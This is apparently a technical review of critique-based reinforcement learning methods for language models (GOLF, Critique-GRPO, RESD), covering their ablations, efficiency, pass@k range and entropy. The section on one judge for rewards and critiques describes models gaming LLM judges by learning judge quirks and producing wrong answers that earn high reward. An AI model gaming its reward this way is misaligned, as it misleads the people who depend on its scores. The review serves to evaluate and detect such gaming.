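| 69.67, as in the tables | 5.9 points (12.2%) | 9.2 points (18.9%) |
| 53.42, its win rate without length control | 1.9 points (4.2%) | 5.1 points (11.5%) |
| 48.7, implied by the 12.7% gain | 0.7 points (1.6%) | 4.0 points (9.1%) |
| AlpacaEval left out | 2.3 points (5.4%) | 6.1 points (14.5%) |

The critiques remain useful in every row. The benefit of siblings is much less certain, because it almost disappears at 48.7 and would be zero at 45.9. At 48.7, GOLF would also do worse on AlpacaEval than either of its reduced versions.

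### How much of GOLF's lead comes from siblings?

GOLF without siblings and Critique-GRPO use roughly the same feedback, one failed attempt and its critique, but their scores differ. Siblings alone therefore don't explain GOLF's advantage. The next table shows the scores for Llama on the four benchmarks of the chat ablation. It also includes GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, which generates as many answers as GOLF.

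| Training | Four benchmarks | Without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 36.2 | 33.9 |
| Critique-GRPO | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| GOLF without critiques | 39.6 | 35.8 |
| GOLF without siblings | 42.9 | 39.6 |
| GOLF | 48.8 | 41.9 |

GOLF without siblings beats Critique-GRPO by 5.9 points, and adding siblings contributes another 5.9. Without AlpacaEval, these gains are 4.8 and 2.3 points. So at least half of GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO in this comparison comes from something other than siblings. The extra answers, the training on refinements and the injection rule are all possible causes.

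GOLF without critiques is barely better than GRPO with the same number of answers, and the two are almost equal when AlpacaEval is left out. Using the model's other attempts without critiques raised scores on WildBench and Arena-Hard v2 but lowered the creative writing score to 55.91, compared with 64.21 for GRPO with 16 attempts and 62.95 with eight. These results fit the earlier evidence that a model has trouble using failed attempts when nothing identifies their good parts.

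The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that siblings become useful once the model also has critiques. Without AlpacaEval, the gain is 2.3 points, close to the 2.6 points that siblings added for Huai and colleagues, though they edited written instructions instead of training a model. The gain in the GOLF study is also uneven, since siblings added 4.4 points on Arena-Hard v2 and 5.3 in creative writing but lowered the WildBench score by 2.9.

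### Steps, answers and computation

According to the paper's abstract, GOLF improves sample efficiency 2.2-fold. On AlpacaEval, it reached GRPO's final score after 80 training steps instead of 180, which is 2.25 times as fast. It was 2.3 times as fast on WildBench and 2.1 times as fast on Arena-Hard v2.

These ratios count steps, but in each step GOLF generates 16 answers per prompt and GRPO only eight. With 64 prompts per step, the totals on AlpacaEval are:

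GRPO: 180 × 64 × 8 = 92,160 answers

GOLF: 80 × 64 × 16 = 81,920 answers

GOLF is about 1.1 times as efficient as GRPO when efficiency is measured by answers generated rather than training steps. It is slightly more efficient than that if some prompts need no refinements because every attempt succeeded. On code, where the paper reports a 1.5-fold improvement, GOLF would reach GRPO's accuracy in two thirds of the steps but generate a third more answers, making it less efficient than GRPO by this measure.

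Even this count doesn't include the extra computation needed to process GOLF's longer prompts. In chat, the 235-billion-parameter judge also has to assess each refinement. The time this adds depends on the hardware and the length of the answers, and the paper doesn't report computing times.

The measure also depends on the chosen target. GRPO's score rises slowly near the end of training, so a method that ends only slightly higher can reach GRPO's final score many steps earlier. GRPO scored 43.19 on AlpacaEval with eight attempts and 46.66 with 16, so the 16-attempt run must also have passed 43.19 before its best point, but the paper doesn't show that run's learning curve.

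The earlier comparison with equal sampling is better evidence for GOLF. GOLF averaged 49.55 on the five chat benchmarks, while GRPO with 16 attempts averaged 41.08. This lead of 8.5 points shrinks to 4.8 without AlpacaEval, and to 4.3 if GOLF's AlpacaEval score is 48.7.

Huang and colleagues made this comparison only for Llama in chat, where 16 attempts raised GRPO's score by 2.2 points. The same gain in math would remove most of GOLF's three-point lead there.

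### One judge for rewards and critiques

In chat, a single Qwen model assigns the rewards and writes the critiques, so better feedback could raise the trained model's rewards without making its answers more useful. Math and code avoid this risk because programs assign the rewards. Suppose the Qwen judge overrates answers with many headings. Its critiques may recommend headings, the refinements will include them, and the judge will then reward those refinements. With GRPO, the model would have to discover this preference by chance, while GOLF can describe it in the prompt.

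In the ablation, removing the critiques from the chat version takes away both good advice and information about the judge's preferences. Losing either could explain part of the drop in performance.

The main text and tables list GPT-4o as the judge for all the chat benchmarks in the final tests, although the appendix lists GPT-4.1 for Arena-Hard v2 and creative writing. Both come from a different company than the Qwen model that judges answers in training, so a quirk of the Qwen model alone shouldn't raise the scores, but a preference that the judges share still could. Training also uses GPT-4o's reference answers, which could favour GOLF because it gives the model the most comments from a judge that has seen them.

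Experiments with other methods have shown this risk. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with ordinary judges received steadily higher rewards from the training judge, but their rewards from a stronger judge, used as the gold standard, began to fall. Judges that reason at length before deciding worked better. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with one of them outperformed several leading models on the hard prompts and creative writing in Arena-Hard v2. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be better than those models in general, so a very high score on this benchmark may partly reflect features that judges reward.

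*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used language models without special training to judge grade-school math and found them easy to exploit through reinforcement learning. The answers that fooled them were ordinary-looking wrong solutions, so reading a few of a model's chat answers might not reveal the problem either.

GPT-4o is also a weak judge by current standards. *Reliability without Validity* tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with known labels. It measured how well each judge agreed with those labels using kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.309, compared with 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. If both labels are equally common, 0.309 corresponds to choosing correctly about 65% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to make real differences between models look smaller, but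 systematic mistakes could favour one training method.

Small differences can also change when the same judge repeats the test. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a Gemini judge reversed one published AlpacaEval ranking of two nearly tied models in 4 of 10 repetitions. This matters for Qwen-3-8B, where GOLF's length-controlled score is only 2.1 points above Critique-GRPO's, but it can't explain the 26-point gap on Llama.

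Huang and colleagues neither had people compare the answers nor repeated the evaluation with newer judges, either of which would test how much of the chat gain reflects better answers. Their math and instruction gains are smaller but easier to trust on this point, because no judge model was used.

### What a replication would need

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of GOLF's results. LuckyyySTA's repository doesn't list trained models or training logs. The paper by Huang and colleagues also had no linked models on its Hugging Face page, a site for sharing models and data, when readers discussed it there. Without the trained models, other researchers can't measure the length of GOLF's AlpacaEval answers or score them with a different judge.

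Repeating the chat experiment requires training from the beginning, with 32 GPUs in the published settings and a judge to assess every answer. The math ablation would take less compute to repeat, because a program checks the answers and the critiques need no second model. Several runs of GOLF with and without siblings would show whether the 1.8-point gain persists, and a version with extra attempts but no feedback would show how much of GOLF's lead depends on either source.

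## Does training on both sources widen the range of problems a model can solve?

GOLF's ablations measured accuracy, which can improve just because a model more reliably solves problems it already solved sometimes. The results therefore don't show whether feedback helps it solve new ones. Researchers usually use pass@k at a large k to measure the range of problems a model can solve, and they disagree about whether ordinary reinforcement learning on scores widens or narrows it.

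### How accuracy can rise while the range shrinks

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with their versions trained by reinforcement learning on math, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In another run, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 tries (pass@256).

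As a hypothetical example, training might raise the chance of solving one problem from 30% to 80% per attempt and lower the chance of solving another from 1% to 0.01%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

When the second problem's success rate per try falls from 1% to 0.01%, accuracy hardly changes, but 256 tries will almost certainly fail to solve a problem they would almost certainly have solved before.

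Yue and colleagues found signs of this in real models. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a rate of exactly zero. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problem that the untrained one couldn't. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the range of problems the untrained models solved. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that one untrained model solved, 24 had at least one answer with sound reasoning.

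By contrast, a model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its untrained version at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model use the abilities it already has, while a teacher can add new ones. If they are right, outside feedback is more likely than additional scores to widen the range of problems a model can solve.

### Is narrowing inevitable?

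Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that, under certain conditions, an update that raises accuracy must lower the chance of solving at least one problem. The proof treats a language model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies, and training changes only how often it chooses each one. If each strategy is the only one that solves some problems, then making one strategy more likely makes another less likely, and the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that need the other. The untrained model outperforms the trained one at large k, when each gets many attempts per problem, only if the hardest problems are among those the trained model has become less likely to solve.

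Liu shows that the theorem's conditions matter with a counterexample in which three strategies are each the best at one of three problems, and the third is nearly as good as the other two at their own problems. Moving probability to the third strategy makes one problem much easier and none harder. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't cover a critique that teaches the model a method it would never have tried. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the same distinction: without outside exploration, reinforcement learning mainly reweights answers that the model already samples.

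Other researchers blame the measure or say that training stopped too early. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) is the most careful check of the basic observation. Yang counted a crossover as established only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one, after accounting for the reuse of the same answers at neighbouring points on a pass@k curve. Yang tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met this standard, and only narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing several models. Four of the nine had been prominent examples in the study by Yue and colleagues.

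The token limit can change the result. At 8,000 tokens, one model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers before reinforcement learning and 12.2% after, and there was no crossover. A crossover appeared at 16,000 tokens, but it could have been due to chance. At 32,000 it was statistically significant.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models had real crossovers. One was 7.6 points ahead of its untrained version at k = 1 and 2.0 points behind at k = 128. The other, ProRL, which had unusually long training, went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. Neither 7-billion-parameter model showed a clear loss. In another experiment, four versions of GRPO fell behind the same untrained model at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given solutions, stayed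 ahead throughout.

So training does narrow the range of problems that some models can solve, but by less than the early curves implied. Yang found that most hard problems became easier after training. The whole loss came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the untrained model could solve and the trained one never did. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the untrained model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other.

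On these stuck problems, a model's attempts share the same mistake, so they offer little useful feedback on each other and the correction has to come from outside. It may also have to come early in training. When Yang gave trained models up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, they still failed most of the stuck problems.

### Rewarding rare successes

One response to narrowing is to train for pass@k directly. If p is the chance that one attempt solves a problem, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises it by

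k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

times that increase. With k = 8, this factor is 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 6.9 at p = 0.02. Training for pass@8 therefore gives the harder problem about 110 times as much weight as the easier one, whereas training for accuracy weights them equally. A related idea, which *When Correct Solutions Repeat* tested, is to give more credit to correct solutions that are rare in their group.

Both approaches need a correct solution to reward, so they can't help when every attempt in a group fails. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a problem already counts as solved at large k once it has produced one correct attempt, so further updates on it can't widen the range but still make the model's answers more uniform. This argument leaves out what a model learns on one problem and uses on another, and such learning probably explains why most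 hard problems in Yang's tests became easier. The argument still shows that feedback can help most in groups where every attempt failed, which are the only groups where GOLF injects refinements.

### The pass@k curves of GOLF and Critique-GRPO

Huang and colleagues report pass@k for Qwen-3-8B on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with k from 1 to 128. GOLF scores higher than both GRPO and the untrained model across that range. At k = 1, it leads GRPO by 3.6 points on AIME and 2.1 points on AMC, and Huang and colleagues report that this lead grows as k increases. In the study by Yue and colleagues, by contrast, the advantage of training shrank as k increased and then reversed.

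The curves are encouraging but are only weak evidence. The two tests have only 70 problems between them, while Yang needed more than 1,000 to confirm a gap of two points. The curves also stop at k = 128, and the GRPO models in Yang's longest experiment didn't fall behind until about k = 200. Huang and colleagues used Qwen-3-8B with its long reasoning mode turned off, so some of the gain over the untrained model may come from bringing back abilities it already had in the other mode. This doesn't affect the comparison with GRPO, which started from the same point.

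Even if GOLF's lead over GRPO is real, the paper doesn't show that it comes from mixing the two sources. It has no pass@k curves for GOLF with only critiques, GOLF with only siblings, or GRPO with 16 attempts. The missing GRPO curve matters because Yue and colleagues found that raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 in ordinary training slightly improved pass@k.

Critique-GRPO shows that a model can gain such a lead without seeing its other attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which Qwen3-8B critiques each of its attempts on its own, with the correct answer in view. This version beat GRPO on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k from 1 to 256. On AIME 2024, the lead was 10 to 16.7 points, or three to five problems, for k between 1 and 4. They also plot the untrained model, but report a lead only over GRPO and supervised fine-tuning.

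The evaluation's limit of 8,192 tokens per answer could account for part of this lead. Qwen3-8B often writes long answers, and Critique-GRPO made them shorter, so the limit may have cut off fewer of them. Yang's results show that such a difference can hide a crossover, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many answers were incomplete.

### Does higher entropy mean a wider range?

Both papers also point to entropy, a measure of how random a model's choice of the next token is. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy at that position is

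−(sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log p(v))

Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06. A low average over many positions means the model writes nearly the same thing every time, so extra attempts add little.

In ordinary GRPO, entropy tends to fall quickly. With GOLF, it settled at a higher level and rose again from time to time. However, Huang and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in chat training, while their pass@k curves are for Qwen-3-8B in math, so they don't show both effects in one model. Zhang and colleagues do show both in Qwen3-8B, where Critique-GRPO with self-critiques kept entropy higher than GRPO did and achieved better pass@k.

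Some of the higher entropy comes directly from training the model on refinements it would have been unlikely to write without feedback, which both methods do. Raising the probability of unlikely tokens makes the model's choices more random, whether or not the new text is useful. When Zhang and colleagues used refinements written by a weaker model, entropy rose above the level reached with self-critiques, but average accuracy was lower, at 65.55% compared with 68.13%.

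Adding randomness after training doesn't restore the range either. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the untrained model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's. A model can vary its wording a lot and still try the same approach every time.

### Learning from failures with reflections and a list of lessons

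More direct evidence on range comes from a method for tasks on which a model almost never succeeds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, start from SDPO, which uses feedback to grade each token of an attempt. Their method, RESD, changes what the feedback contains:

1. The model makes one attempt at a problem, and a program returns a reward and its output.
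2. If the attempt failed, the model writes a reflection on the likely cause and the correction that would have avoided it.
3. The model adds any new general lessons to a list that it keeps throughout training. It also marks which existing lessons helped or misled it, and RESD deletes those that misled at least as often as they helped.
4. If the attempt succeeded, RESD stores it as a solution to that problem.
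5. The model grades the attempt as in SDPO, with the lessons, the reflection, the program's output, the attempt itself and any stored solution in its prompt.

RESD thus mixes sources, though differently from GOLF. The program's output comes from outside, but the model interprets it. The stored solution comes from an earlier attempt at the same problem instead of another attempt in the same group, and the lessons carry over from other problems. RESD also puts the failed attempt into the grading prompt. Hübotter and colleagues found that this made SDPO worse in their experiments, but Zhang, Li and colleagues don't test whether RESD would do better without the failed attempt.

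One task, Manufactoria, requires programs in an unfamiliar language that check a tape of coloured symbols for a pattern. In one example, the pattern was BRBR. The model's first program referred to a state that didn't exist and passed no tests. The second passed 84% of them, but it rejected tapes that began with another colour. The reflection identified this mistake, and a rule about skipping irrelevant symbols was added to the list. The third program passed 96% but could get stuck in a loop, and the fourth passed every test.

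The other tasks were simulating bouncing objects in Python, at two levels of difficulty, and FINER, which involves correctly labeling financial terms in company filings. The model went through the training problems once, with up to four rounds of updates on each batch. The table shows mean@4 (accuracy) followed by best@4 on separate test problems. In "SDPO with own successes", a successful attempt also serves as its own model solution.

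| Training | Manufactoria | Bouncing, easy | Bouncing, medium | FINER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 3.0 | 39.3 / 51.9 |
| SDPO | 1.0 / 3.8 | 1.0 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 6.0 | 40.9 / 50.5 |
| SDPO with own successes | 0.6 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 6.0 | 50.3 / 59.1 |
| RESD | 35.8 / 65.9 | 4.3 / 8.0 | 7.3 / 10.0 | 53.7 / 61.1 |

On Manufactoria, RESD solved 87 of the 132 test problems at least once in four tries, while SDPO solved five. That difference is too large to plausibly be chance. The gains over plain SDPO on the bouncing tasks are four or five problems out of 100, which could be.

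Four attempts per problem are too few to show whether RESD widened the range in the disputed sense, by teaching the model to solve new problems, or made rare successes common. The untrained model succeeded in 0.38% of its attempts on Manufactoria. If every problem had that chance of being solved, 256 attempts at each would solve about 62% of the problems, close to what RESD solved in four. Real chances vary between problems, so the true figure is probably lower, but only a test with many more attempts could show which happened. The difference hardly matters for a user who can make only four attempts.

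Early in training, RESD also improved faster than GRPO with eight attempts per problem. Later its performance sometimes fell, and on the easy bouncing task it got worse after about 60 steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest starting with RESD and switching to GRPO once successes are common enough to provide a signal.

### Do successes consolidate and failures open new problems?

An experiment on FINER, where the model already solved about half of the problems before training, separates improvement on problems the model could already solve from success on new ones. The second kind raises best@4, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four tries. For example, if a model tries each of 100 problems four times and ten problems go from two correct answers to four, accuracy rises by 5 points and best@4 stays the same. If ten others go from no correct answers to one, accuracy rises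 by only 2.5 points, but best@4 rises by 10.

In training runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues, plain SDPO with eight attempts per problem could use successful siblings, and it mainly increased the number of problems the model solved every time. A version with one attempt per problem, which had reflections and the list of lessons but no siblings or stored solutions, mainly reduced the number of problems the model never solved.

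This suggests that successful siblings would make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, while failures and comments on them would help it solve new ones. The first effect is to be expected, because a group has a successful sibling only if the model has just solved the problem. A reflection needs only a failure, so it can be written even when every attempt in the group fails.

Huang and colleagues ran a comparison before building GOLF, and its result is consistent with the claim about failures. Adding the model's other failed attempts at a problem to the critiques let it solve 14 more problems but didn't make it more reliable. However, that gain could be due to chance, and the comparison involved no training.

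The FINER experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of training on both sources. The two versions differed in the number of attempts as well as in the feedback, and neither combined reflections with successful siblings. On FINER, RESD raised accuracy by 14.4 points over the untrained model and best@4 by 9.2, so it made the model more reliable as well as widening the range of problems it could solve.

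RESD's ablation is the closest match to the one missing from the GOLF paper, because it removes one source at a time and reports best@4 as well as accuracy. Its scores are the share of test cases passed rather than the share of problems solved, and best@4 takes the highest score from the four attempts at each problem. The table shows how many points each version lost.

| Removed from RESD | Manufactoria, mean@4 | Manufactoria, best@4 | FINER, mean@4 | FINER, best@4 |
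|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections | 25.5 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| List of lessons | 16.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Stored solutions | 16.7 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Removing either reflections or stored solutions lowered best@4 on both tasks, and also on the easy bouncing task, by 0.5 and 3.4 points. So feedback on failures and the model's own successes each added something the other didn't. The losses are small except on Manufactoria, and Zhang, Li and colleagues chose the best point in each run using the same measures they report.

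The drops in score don't match the proposed roles, in which stored solutions make the model more reliable and reflections widen the range of problems it can solve. If stored solutions only improved reliability, removing them should have lowered mean@4 much more than best@4. On Manufactoria, it lowered both by about 16 points, and on the easy bouncing task, removing stored solutions lowered best@4 more than removing reflections did. Removing reflections lowered best@4 more than mean@4 on FINER, as expected, but lowered mean@4 more on Manufactoria.

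When Huang and colleagues compared critiques with the model's other, failed attempts at the same problem, critiques improved both the range of problems the model could solve and how reliably it solved them.

A better explanation may be that feedback widens the range when it reaches problems the model can't yet solve, whether it comes from a success or a failure. Complete solutions from outside the model can reach such problems. DeepSeek-R1's solutions raised pass@k at every k in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and grading with reference solutions gave Kara and Ersoy a higher pass@12 than GRPO, although only by three problems. A stored success can reach other problems indirectly if it demonstrates a technique they share. This seems more likely on Manufactoria, where every program uses the same small language, than on competition math, where the problems vary more.
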